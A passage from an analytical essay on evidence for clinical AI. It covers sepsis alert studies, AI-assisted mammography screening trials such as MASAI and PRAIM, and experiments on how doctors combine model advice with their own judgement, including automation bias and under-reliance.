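The best-known favourable results for sepsis also come from studies without randomisation. TREWS is a machine-learning model for sepsis from Johns Hopkins University, whose designers worked with nurses and intensive-care doctors from the start. At the clinicians' suggestion, the version in use alerts only after a sign of organ damage, which delays warnings but reduces false alarms. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits at five hospitals and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

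Clinicians responded far better to these alerts than to the Epic model's. The evidence on survival comes from comparing patients with sepsis by how clinicians responded to their alerts. Fewer died among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert was answered later or not at all.

But clinicians do not answer alerts at random. They may be quick when the patient has an obvious infection, and slow when the symptoms are puzzling or the ward is overwhelmed, and puzzling cases and overwhelmed wards are dangerous in themselves. Suppose that there are 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis, 10% of whom die, and 1,000 with puzzling sepsis, 20% of whom die, and that the speed of the answer affects nobody. If clinicians answer 80% of the obvious alerts promptly and 40% of the puzzling ones, the figures are:

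| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt answer | 1,200 | 160 | 13.3% |
| Late or no answer | 800 | 140 | 17.5% |

Prompt responses to alerts can appear to prevent about a quarter of deaths even when they have no effect. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as in CLOT. The TREWS researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but as with the stethoscope, this probably removed only part of the bias. Because TREWS had flagged every patient being compared, the comparison cannot show what would have happened without TREWS.

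### COMPOSER: before and after

COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, went live in two emergency departments in December 2022. Beforehand, its team surveyed the nurses, redesigned the alert in response, and ran a silent trial in which doctors reviewed the outputs. The model can return "indeterminate" when a patient's data look unlike anything it was trained on.

The alert goes to nurses because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and will not see a message until opening the right record. The nurse must choose "no infection suspected", "treatment in progress" or "will notify", which means telling the doctor immediately. Nurses saw fewer than two alerts a month each on average, and chose to notify the doctor in over half of cases. The positive predictive value in earlier testing was about 20%, similar to that of Epic's second version. Staff can apparently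 tolerate many false alarms if each person gets few of them.

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the two years before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers used a statistical model of trends, seasons and patients' characteristics to estimate that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, which gives an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths.

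More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a prediction that the death rate would have risen without the alert. The prediction may be right, since the alert was launched in December and sepsis is deadlier in winter. But its uncertainty range ran from 9.8% to 13.0%, so the true benefit could have been very small. Deaths fell clearly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison department without the alert. It also did not count antibiotics given needlessly to flagged patients who had no sepsis.

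Few randomised trials have tested machine-learning models for sepsis. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies looked beyond accuracy. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. Time to antibiotics is a process measure, but it is plausibly linked to survival in sepsis.

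### A three-item rule in Saudi hospitals

SCREEN, the largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert, used a scoring rule rather than a learned model. Patients got one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness, and two points within 12 hours set off an alert. The rule is crude and can miss early sepsis.

The response was much more elaborate. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, set it out as follows:

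1. The bedside nurse gets a message and must record having told a doctor.
2. The doctor gets a message on opening the record and must assess the patient and state whether sepsis is likely.
3. The nurse in charge of the ward gets an alert on a mobile device.
4. Managers see how many alerts staff answered and how quickly, and discuss the figures with the wards every two weeks.

The hospitals also trained each group of wards before its alerts began. On wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged 73% and doctors 72%.

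SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, a form of cluster-randomised trial in which all wards eventually get the tool, in random order. All 45 wards began with silent alerts, and about every two months five more switched to visible ones. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reported the results for 60,055 patients. On wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with silent alerts. After adjustment for the period and other factors, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

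Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objects that the benefit appears only after adjustment. But some adjustment is essential in a stepped-wedge trial. The patients without alerts mostly came in 2019 and early 2020, and those with alerts came later, during the pandemic. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients in the alert group had Covid-19 on admission, against 5.2% in the other group. Equal crude death rates could well hide a benefit if the alert group was sicker. However, the adjusted result depends on how well the statistical model separates the alert's effect from the pandemic's. Some wards also dropped out for a time when the hospitals turned them into intensive care units.

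The size of the effect is also surprising. The trial's estimate of one death avoided for every 206 patients screened implies about 143 fewer deaths in the alert group. In that group, 4,299 patients set off an alert, and 80.8% of them received new antibiotics, compared with 72.2% of similar patients on the other wards. That difference amounts to about 370 extra people treated. If the extra antibiotics explained all the avoided deaths, they would have saved one life for every two or three extra people treated. Other patients may also have benefited from earlier treatment and closer monitoring, but it seems more likely that the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

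The trial also found signs of harm. Patients in the alert group had more cardiac-arrest calls, more dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotics. But they needed fewer drugs to raise their blood pressure and had fewer new drug-resistant bacteria. The trial counted only deaths in hospital, so it could not show whether more people were alive after 90 days.

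### Weaker machine, better process

The kidney alert detected its condition almost perfectly, but whoever opened the record had to decide how to respond, and the alert did not help patients overall. SCREEN used a much cruder rule, but the hospitals organised the response, and deaths seem to have fallen. This contrast is consistent with Kasparov's second claim but doesn't prove it, because the diseases also differ. Early antibiotics work against sepsis, and nothing comparable exists for most kidney injuries, so the difference in results may come from the diseases and have little to do with the process.

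Comparing TREWS with the first Epic model also does not show whether the model or the process mattered, because TREWS had both a more accurate model and a better process. COMPOSER's results have the same limitation, because it too combined a good model with careful preparation.

On its own, SCREEN supports the narrower claim that a simple rule with an organised response can do better than no alert. A small randomised trial of Epic's original model also found a benefit. In one emergency department, the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Boussina and colleagues caution that no other hospital has repeated the result. If the result holds, a model that failed in Michigan helped patients in a department where pharmacists were also ready to act on its alerts.

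Hospitals that moved from the first version of Epic's model to the second left the rest of the workflow alone, so comparing deaths before and after could have given some idea of what a better model achieves by itself. A proper test of Kasparov's claim, which none of these studies ran, would randomly assign some wards to a simple rule with an organised response and others to a more accurate model that only shows a pop-up.

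## Breast cancer screening under two different processes

The history of breast screening allows a rough comparison of two ways of working with similar software, which none of the hospital trials made. From about 2000, American radiologists used programs that marked areas on breast X-rays for them to check, and large studies found little or no benefit. In a Swedish trial that began in 2021, a newer program also decided how many radiologists would read each woman's images, and the radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The disease and the task were much the same in both cases, but the software had improved as well as the process.

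### Readers, recalls and interval cancers

Screening programmes offer regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to women without symptoms. Britain invites women aged 50 to 71 every three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, and Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months to two years. If a radiologist sees something suspicious, the service recalls the woman for more tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. Most recalled women don't have cancer. Radiologists typically find four to six cancers in every 1,000 women they screen.

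In double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram, and doctors discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, a 2008 trial report, says that a second reader increased detection by 4% to 14% in several studies. Double reading was standard in at least 12 European countries by then, but few American practices used it. The researcher Gromet, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, said most practices could not afford it or find the staff.

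An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these cancers grow quickly after the mammogram, and others were already visible on it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) describes 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. When radiologists looked back at the earlier mammograms, they saw signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%). More careful reading by people could therefore have caught at most about a third of these cancers, and software could have caught more only if it can see signs that people cannot.

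### Marks added to an unchanged task

The older programs are called computer-aided detection, or CAD. A radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first, then turn on the program's marks and look again at the marked spots. The same radiologist still read every image and made every decision.

American regulators approved CAD in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare raised its payments for it in 2002. Radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, but for 74% of those in Medicare by 2008. It eventually cost more than $400 million a year. Fenton, Xing and colleagues (2013) observe in *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* that it spread quickly although evidence on its effects was limited and conflicting.

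AuntMinnie describes two of the conflicting studies. Gromet's group found that CAD made a single reader more sensitive and raised recalls only slightly. A 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton found that it did not make readers more accurate. Fenton's team followed 43 facilities in three states, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. The results at those seven were:

| Per 1,000 screening mammograms | Before CAD | With CAD |
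|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| – invasive | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| – in situ | 1.17 | 1.57 |

With computer-aided detection (CAD), the facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 and found almost no extra cancers. Sensitivity appeared to rise from 80% to 84%, but only 156 women at these facilities had cancer in the period with CAD, so the rise could be due to chance.

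A larger study, published in 2015, covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when many radiologists had already had years to get used to CAD. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was about 91.5% either way. There were no longer extra false alarms with CAD, but there was still no sign of a benefit.

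Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83% with it and 90% without it. This difference is uncertain because they read few mammograms without CAD. They may have been too ready to dismiss anything CAD did not mark, a risk that later experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice test more directly.

The number of false marks probably explains much of the disappointment. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test on 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. The program averaged 2.8 marks per case and marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer (82%). Even if it had marked every cancer, a mark would have multiplied the odds of cancer by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2. A mark therefore gave almost no information about whether a woman had cancer, and could help only by drawing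 attention to the right spot.

The 19 radiologists in the test identified the cancer in 42% of their readings with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 32% without it. But with CAD they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%, and all 19 recalled more women overall.

About a quarter of the women in that test had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in real screening. If CAD could help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who take the marks seriously will recall many healthy women, which seems consistent with the 2007 results. Others will have learned to ignore the marks and so gain nothing from CAD, which may explain the 2015 results.

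### A risk score that assigns the readers

The Swedish trial, MASAI, took place at four screening sites. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, set out how it worked for women in the AI group:

1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers set it so that about a tenth of examinations get each score.
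2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. In the trial, 7.2% scored 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score before and during the reading.
4. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marks suspicious spots. The marks stay hidden at first, and the radiologist turns them on at the end of the reading.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers her case to a consensus meeting. The riskiest 1% or so carry an extra flag, and radiologists have instructions to recall these women unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.

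If the software gave no score, two radiologists read the examination, as usual. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's risk score first and only later saw where it had marked suspicious areas. Showing the score first was meant to influence them, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is very unlikely in a batch of images should raise fewer false alarms, and those who know that it is fairly common should look harder. In the simulated protocols for knee scans, by contrast, radiologists never saw the model's answer.

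The results for the whole trial were:

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women, and 76 more of the women they recalled had cancer. They recalled women after only 39% of the examinations with the extra flag, so they were not simply following the software.

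The 29% difference may be somewhat too high. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women: 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference of 20%. Those figures imply about 7.2 and 4.5 per 1,000 among the remaining women, a difference of about 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the AI better. But part of the increase in the difference came from a lower detection rate in the group without AI. Better use of the AI does not explain this, so chance probably contributed.

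*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers over two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76 per 1,000), with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI process "non-inferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out a 20% increase. The result narrowly met that standard.

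MASAI therefore gives good evidence that a screening service can drop most second readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but it does not establish that interval cancers fall. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries The Lancet's announcement, states the 12% reduction as a finding, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59), but these numbers are small.

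### PRAIM: a safety net for two readers

A German study called PRAIM used AI differently. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI's two functions. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal". It also provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these to be normal, an alert showed the suspicious spot and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

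Among 260,739 women screened with AI, the alert appeared in 2,233 cases. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, and 204 of these women had cancer. About one alert in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, which is far better than thousands of false marks for each extra cancer. (Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have caught some of them.)

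The study estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, while the recall rate was similar. This is much weaker evidence than MASAI's because the women were not randomly assigned to groups. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing a viewer. Some read the normal examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. This tended to put cancers in the comparison group.

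The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the statistical correction. The correction goes in the expected direction, and the method showed almost no effect in a placebo comparison. But the correction also turned a clearly higher recall rate with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) into a slightly lower one. A randomised trial would not need such a large adjustment. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

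### Better software or a better division of work?

MASAI's software was far more selective than the old programs. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the same version on past examinations from Norway's programme. The software gave its top score, which is meant for about a tenth of examinations, to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45% of the interval cancers.

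MASAI's division of work would have been hard to run with the older marks. Going by the test of 120 mammograms, a service that sent every marked mammogram to two readers would still have needed both readers for more than four in five mammograms. Much of the saving in MASAI comes from the rule for assigning readers, but that rule works only because the score separates high-risk from low-risk examinations so well.

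Modern software has not produced the same gain everywhere. Hernström and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Hungary in which AI increased detection by only 4% to 5% compared with double reading. In the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's results during their first reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Examinations with a high AI score went to a consensus meeting. Hernström and colleagues offer two plausible explanations for MASAI's larger gain. Its software was different, and its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks while they read.

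The older software may also have been more useful in a different process. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) aimed to compare one reader using CAD with two readers among 31,057 women, and concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to double reading. This may be compatible with the 2015 American study, which found that CAD added nothing to a single reader. That study's confidence interval for cancer detection ran from about 16% lower to 15% higher, so it could have missed a gain of around 10%, roughly what a second reader adds. Software that does little for a single reader, who already has to check everything, might still save a second reader's time.

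Workload fell because the work was divided differently, which the better model made safe. The rise in detection is probably due more to the model, but MASAI changed the number of readers, the scores and the marks together, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed. To help separate these effects, a trial could give the same software to two groups, one using marks alone with double reading for everyone and the other using the full MASAI process.

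Improving the model may not help much with the cancers that radiologists miss. In the Norwegian data, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score did not increase. This was one product tested on old images, and others may do better.

### Extra cancers that may not matter

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. It leads to surgery, radiotherapy and worry with no benefit, and nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed. In situ cancers are a particular concern because many grow slowly or not at all. The older programs found more of them, and Diagnostic Imaging quotes the 2013 Medicare study's lead author as saying that some might never have been noticed without CAD.

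In PRAIM, in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which was more than half of the total gain. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance.

MASAI's results look better, because 53 of its 76 extra cancers were invasive and none of the extra in situ cancers was of the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that this points to real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But even an invasive cancer can be harmless if it grows slowly enough, and the largest rise among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. However, the AI group also had more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, though the numbers were small (16 against 6).

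Screening and interval cancers together totalled 420 with AI and 355 without. If the AI had only found cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years, these totals should have been about equal. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 65 additional cancers may reflect chance differences between the groups. The rest were either cancers that would have appeared later, which early detection is meant to find, or cancers that would never have caused harm.

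Higher sensitivity does not by itself show that patients benefited. Gommers and colleagues report that sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338/431) without helping anyone.

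The next screening rounds should be more informative. If the AI found dangerous cancers early, fewer cancers, especially advanced ones, should turn up later among the same women. If it mostly found harmless cancers, later rounds should show little difference in the number of advanced cancers.

MASAI has not shown whether fewer women die when AI is used in screening, and it is probably too small to do so. CNA reports about 2.1 million screenings a year in Britain. The health service estimates that these prevent about 1,300 deaths, or one for every 1,600 screenings. At that rate, screening the 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group once would prevent about 33 deaths. If AI made screening 10% more effective, about three more deaths would be prevented, far too few for a trial of that size to detect.

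### Countries with one reader or two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. A practice could save time only by reading faster or by letting the software clear some women without any human reader. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that their software tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less reading and recalled 15% fewer women, but they would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. An American practice could instead send only the riskiest tenth of mammograms to a second radiologist, which would add about 10% to the number of readings. MASAI tested neither option.

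AI might still improve detection where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. If one radiologist with AI usually does at least as well as two without it, one with AI should do better than one without. But the Swedish radiologists were unusually practised. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, whereas at the American facilities that adopted CAD around 2000, radiologists who read 2,000 or fewer a year handled about half of the mammograms. American radiologists in the 2015 study also recalled about 9% of women, compared with 2% in MASAI. Radiologists who already recall so many women may respond differently to a high AI score.

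Britain uses double reading, so MASAI's process should transfer more easily there. In November 2026, England's health service began inviting women to the EDITH trial, which will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says the trial will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. British women wait three years between screenings, longer than women in Sweden, so a cancer that the single reader misses will have more time to grow before the next screening.

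## Doctors advised by a model that outperforms them

The Swedish MASAI trial did not measure how its software would have done without radiologists, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software's decisions. Other experiments have compared doctors working alone, doctors who could see a model's output, and the model alone, with its output taken as the decision. In many of them, the model alone did best, and doctors who saw its output did better than unaided doctors but not as well as the model.

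### Radiologists and a model from 2019

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the chance of each abnormality. For some patients, they also saw the predictions of CheXpert, a 2019 model. For some patients, they saw the clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results, which the model never received. Five chest specialists supplied the reference standard.

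The model's c-statistic was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to the model's. The predictions improved accuracy when the radiologist was unsure or the model was confident that an abnormality was absent. They reduced it when the model was unsure or the radiologist was confident that nothing was wrong. Giving the radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

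Agarwal and colleagues describe how radiologists combined the two sources with this equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

The AI's evidence is measured by how many times more likely its prediction is for a patient with the abnormality than for one without it. Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own reading (*d*) a weight of 1 each. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is nine times more likely if the abnormality is present. The correct combined estimate is 69%, but the radiologists' weights give 34%. Giving correct AI advice too little weight is called under-reliance.

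The radiologists also mistakenly treated the prediction as new evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and a model have both picked up the same shadow, the model's output should barely change the radiologist's mind. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, but combining the two correctly would have lowered them. This double counting probably explains why some readings got worse, since under-reliance alone only wastes good advice.

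The radiologists knew things that the model did not. Statistically combining their unaided estimates with the model's predictions gave a c-statistic of 0.88, better than the model alone. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve, but radiologists with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found under-reliance on AI recommendations, both in a separate experiment and in a re-analysis of the radiologists' data.

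### GPT-4 and fifty doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known trial of this kind with a language model, but it is old now, having run in late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

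Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That figure comes from three runs through the six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over unaided doctors was 2 to 30 points.

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial rules out a large benefit to doctors but not a modest one. It also notes that nobody tested the suggested reasons for the result, which include poor prompting and doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Lack of practice may also have mattered, since nine of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had used such a model at most once before.

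### A changed order of work

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring to test a more structured process with 70 doctors. They customised GPT-4 to make its own assessment and list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, which removed most of the need for skilful prompting. One group consulted the AI first, while the other wrote down their own answers, pasted them in with the case, and then revised them.

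Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first. When it went second, they averaged 75% on their initial answers, written without AI, and 82% after using it. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted group.

In the second group, the researchers told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A second opinion is less useful when the first has influenced it, as when radiologists see a model's assessment before reading a scan.

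Two other trials measured all three arrangements. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do next for the patients in five cases, with or without GPT-4. McDuff and colleagues asked 20 doctors to list possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, gives the scores for both trials. The last column below is a rough calculation of how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the AI alone was closed when doctors used the AI.

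| Task | Doctors alone | AI-assisted doctors | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, free use of GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, structured use of GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% | 58% or 83% |
| Management, free use of GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Listing diagnoses, Google model | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The first two rows suggest that process matters a great deal, because they used the same cases and model family. But they come from separate trials with different doctors and graders, and GPT-4 may have improved in the year between them. The assisted doctors did not score higher than the AI alone in any row.

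Newer models have widened the gap. Brodeur and colleagues (Science, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1, since superseded. It scored 97% on diagnostic cases, where doctors scored 74%, and 89% on management cases, where doctors scored 34%. They also gave it the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Using what was known at triage, when a patient has just arrived, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients (67.1%), while a doctor working from the same records did so for 42 (55.3%). With so few patients, the size of the lead is uncertain.

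The emergency result is more persuasive than the others because it came from real records, and written cases leave out much of their mess. But the model received only text. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* reports that Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. The study did not test doctors assisted by the model.

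### When a team can beat its adviser

Suppose that an AI's advice is right in a share *a* of cases. Let *r* be the share of the correct advice that the doctor keeps, and *c* the share of the wrong advice that the doctor puts right. Then

team accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*c*

The team is more accurate than the AI alone only if

*r* > 1 − *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

Take an AI that is right 90% of the time and a doctor who corrects half of its mistakes. In 1,000 cases the doctor rescues 50 of the 100 wrong answers, and so comes out ahead only by spoiling fewer than 50 of the 900 right ones. The doctor has to keep more than about 94% of the correct advice. The requirement gets stricter as the AI improves:

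| Accuracy of the AI | Correct advice to keep, if the doctor fixes half of the mistakes | If the doctor fixes a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.6% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Under-reliance lowers *r*, and automation bias lowers *c*. Persuading doctors to trust the AI more usually raises *r* but lowers *c*, and warning them about its mistakes usually does the reverse. To improve accuracy, doctors need to be able to tell good advice from bad, because overruling advice at random reduces accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

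The formula counts every mistake equally, so a doctor who wrongly changes several trivial answers but stops one lethal prescription may make care safer while lowering the team's accuracy. Models do make dangerous mistakes. In a test of 31 language models cited in the Nature Medicine comment, the worst model gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases.

### Right advice rejected, wrong advice accepted

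To measure automation bias, researchers need to know how doctors would have done without the wrong advice. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested 69 doctors on X-rays with several kinds of AI output, some of it wrong. The doctors were less accurate on the images that the AI had got wrong, even when they saw no AI prediction. Images that a model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. A researcher who simply compared doctors' accuracy after right and wrong advice would blame the advice for some mistakes that doctors would have made anyway.

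Researchers can avoid some of this problem by planting the mistakes themselves, because they then choose which cases get bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, along with suggested grades that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggested grade was correct, the least experienced radiologists gave the right grade 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those rates fell to 20% and 46%, so experience protected the radiologists only partly.

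The most experienced radiologists both rejected about 18% of the correct suggestions and followed or failed to correct more than half of the wrong ones. At those rates, a radiologist using a tool that was right 90% of the time would be right about 79% of the time.

AI advice can also mislead doctors who have been trained to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received GPT-4o's unaltered advice on six cases and scored 85% on average. The other half received advice with mistakes the researchers had added to three of the cases, and averaged 73%. The model helped trained doctors greatly when it was right. In an earlier trial by the same group, they scored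 71% with GPT-4o and 43% without it, and the model alone scored higher still. Both groups in that trial had been trained, so it cannot show how much the training contributed to the gain.

In ordinary practice, doctors' reliance on AI can change over months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half of them, while others accepted almost all.

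That trend could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the software or that they had stopped checking it closely, and agreement rates alone cannot distinguish the two. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month with no loss of speed, and patients' death rates did not change.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales could be combined. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

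People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks in which the AI was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than the AI alone. By the formula above, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. The people judging reviews must have rejected at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, doctors are worst at supervising a model on the tasks where it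 outperforms them.

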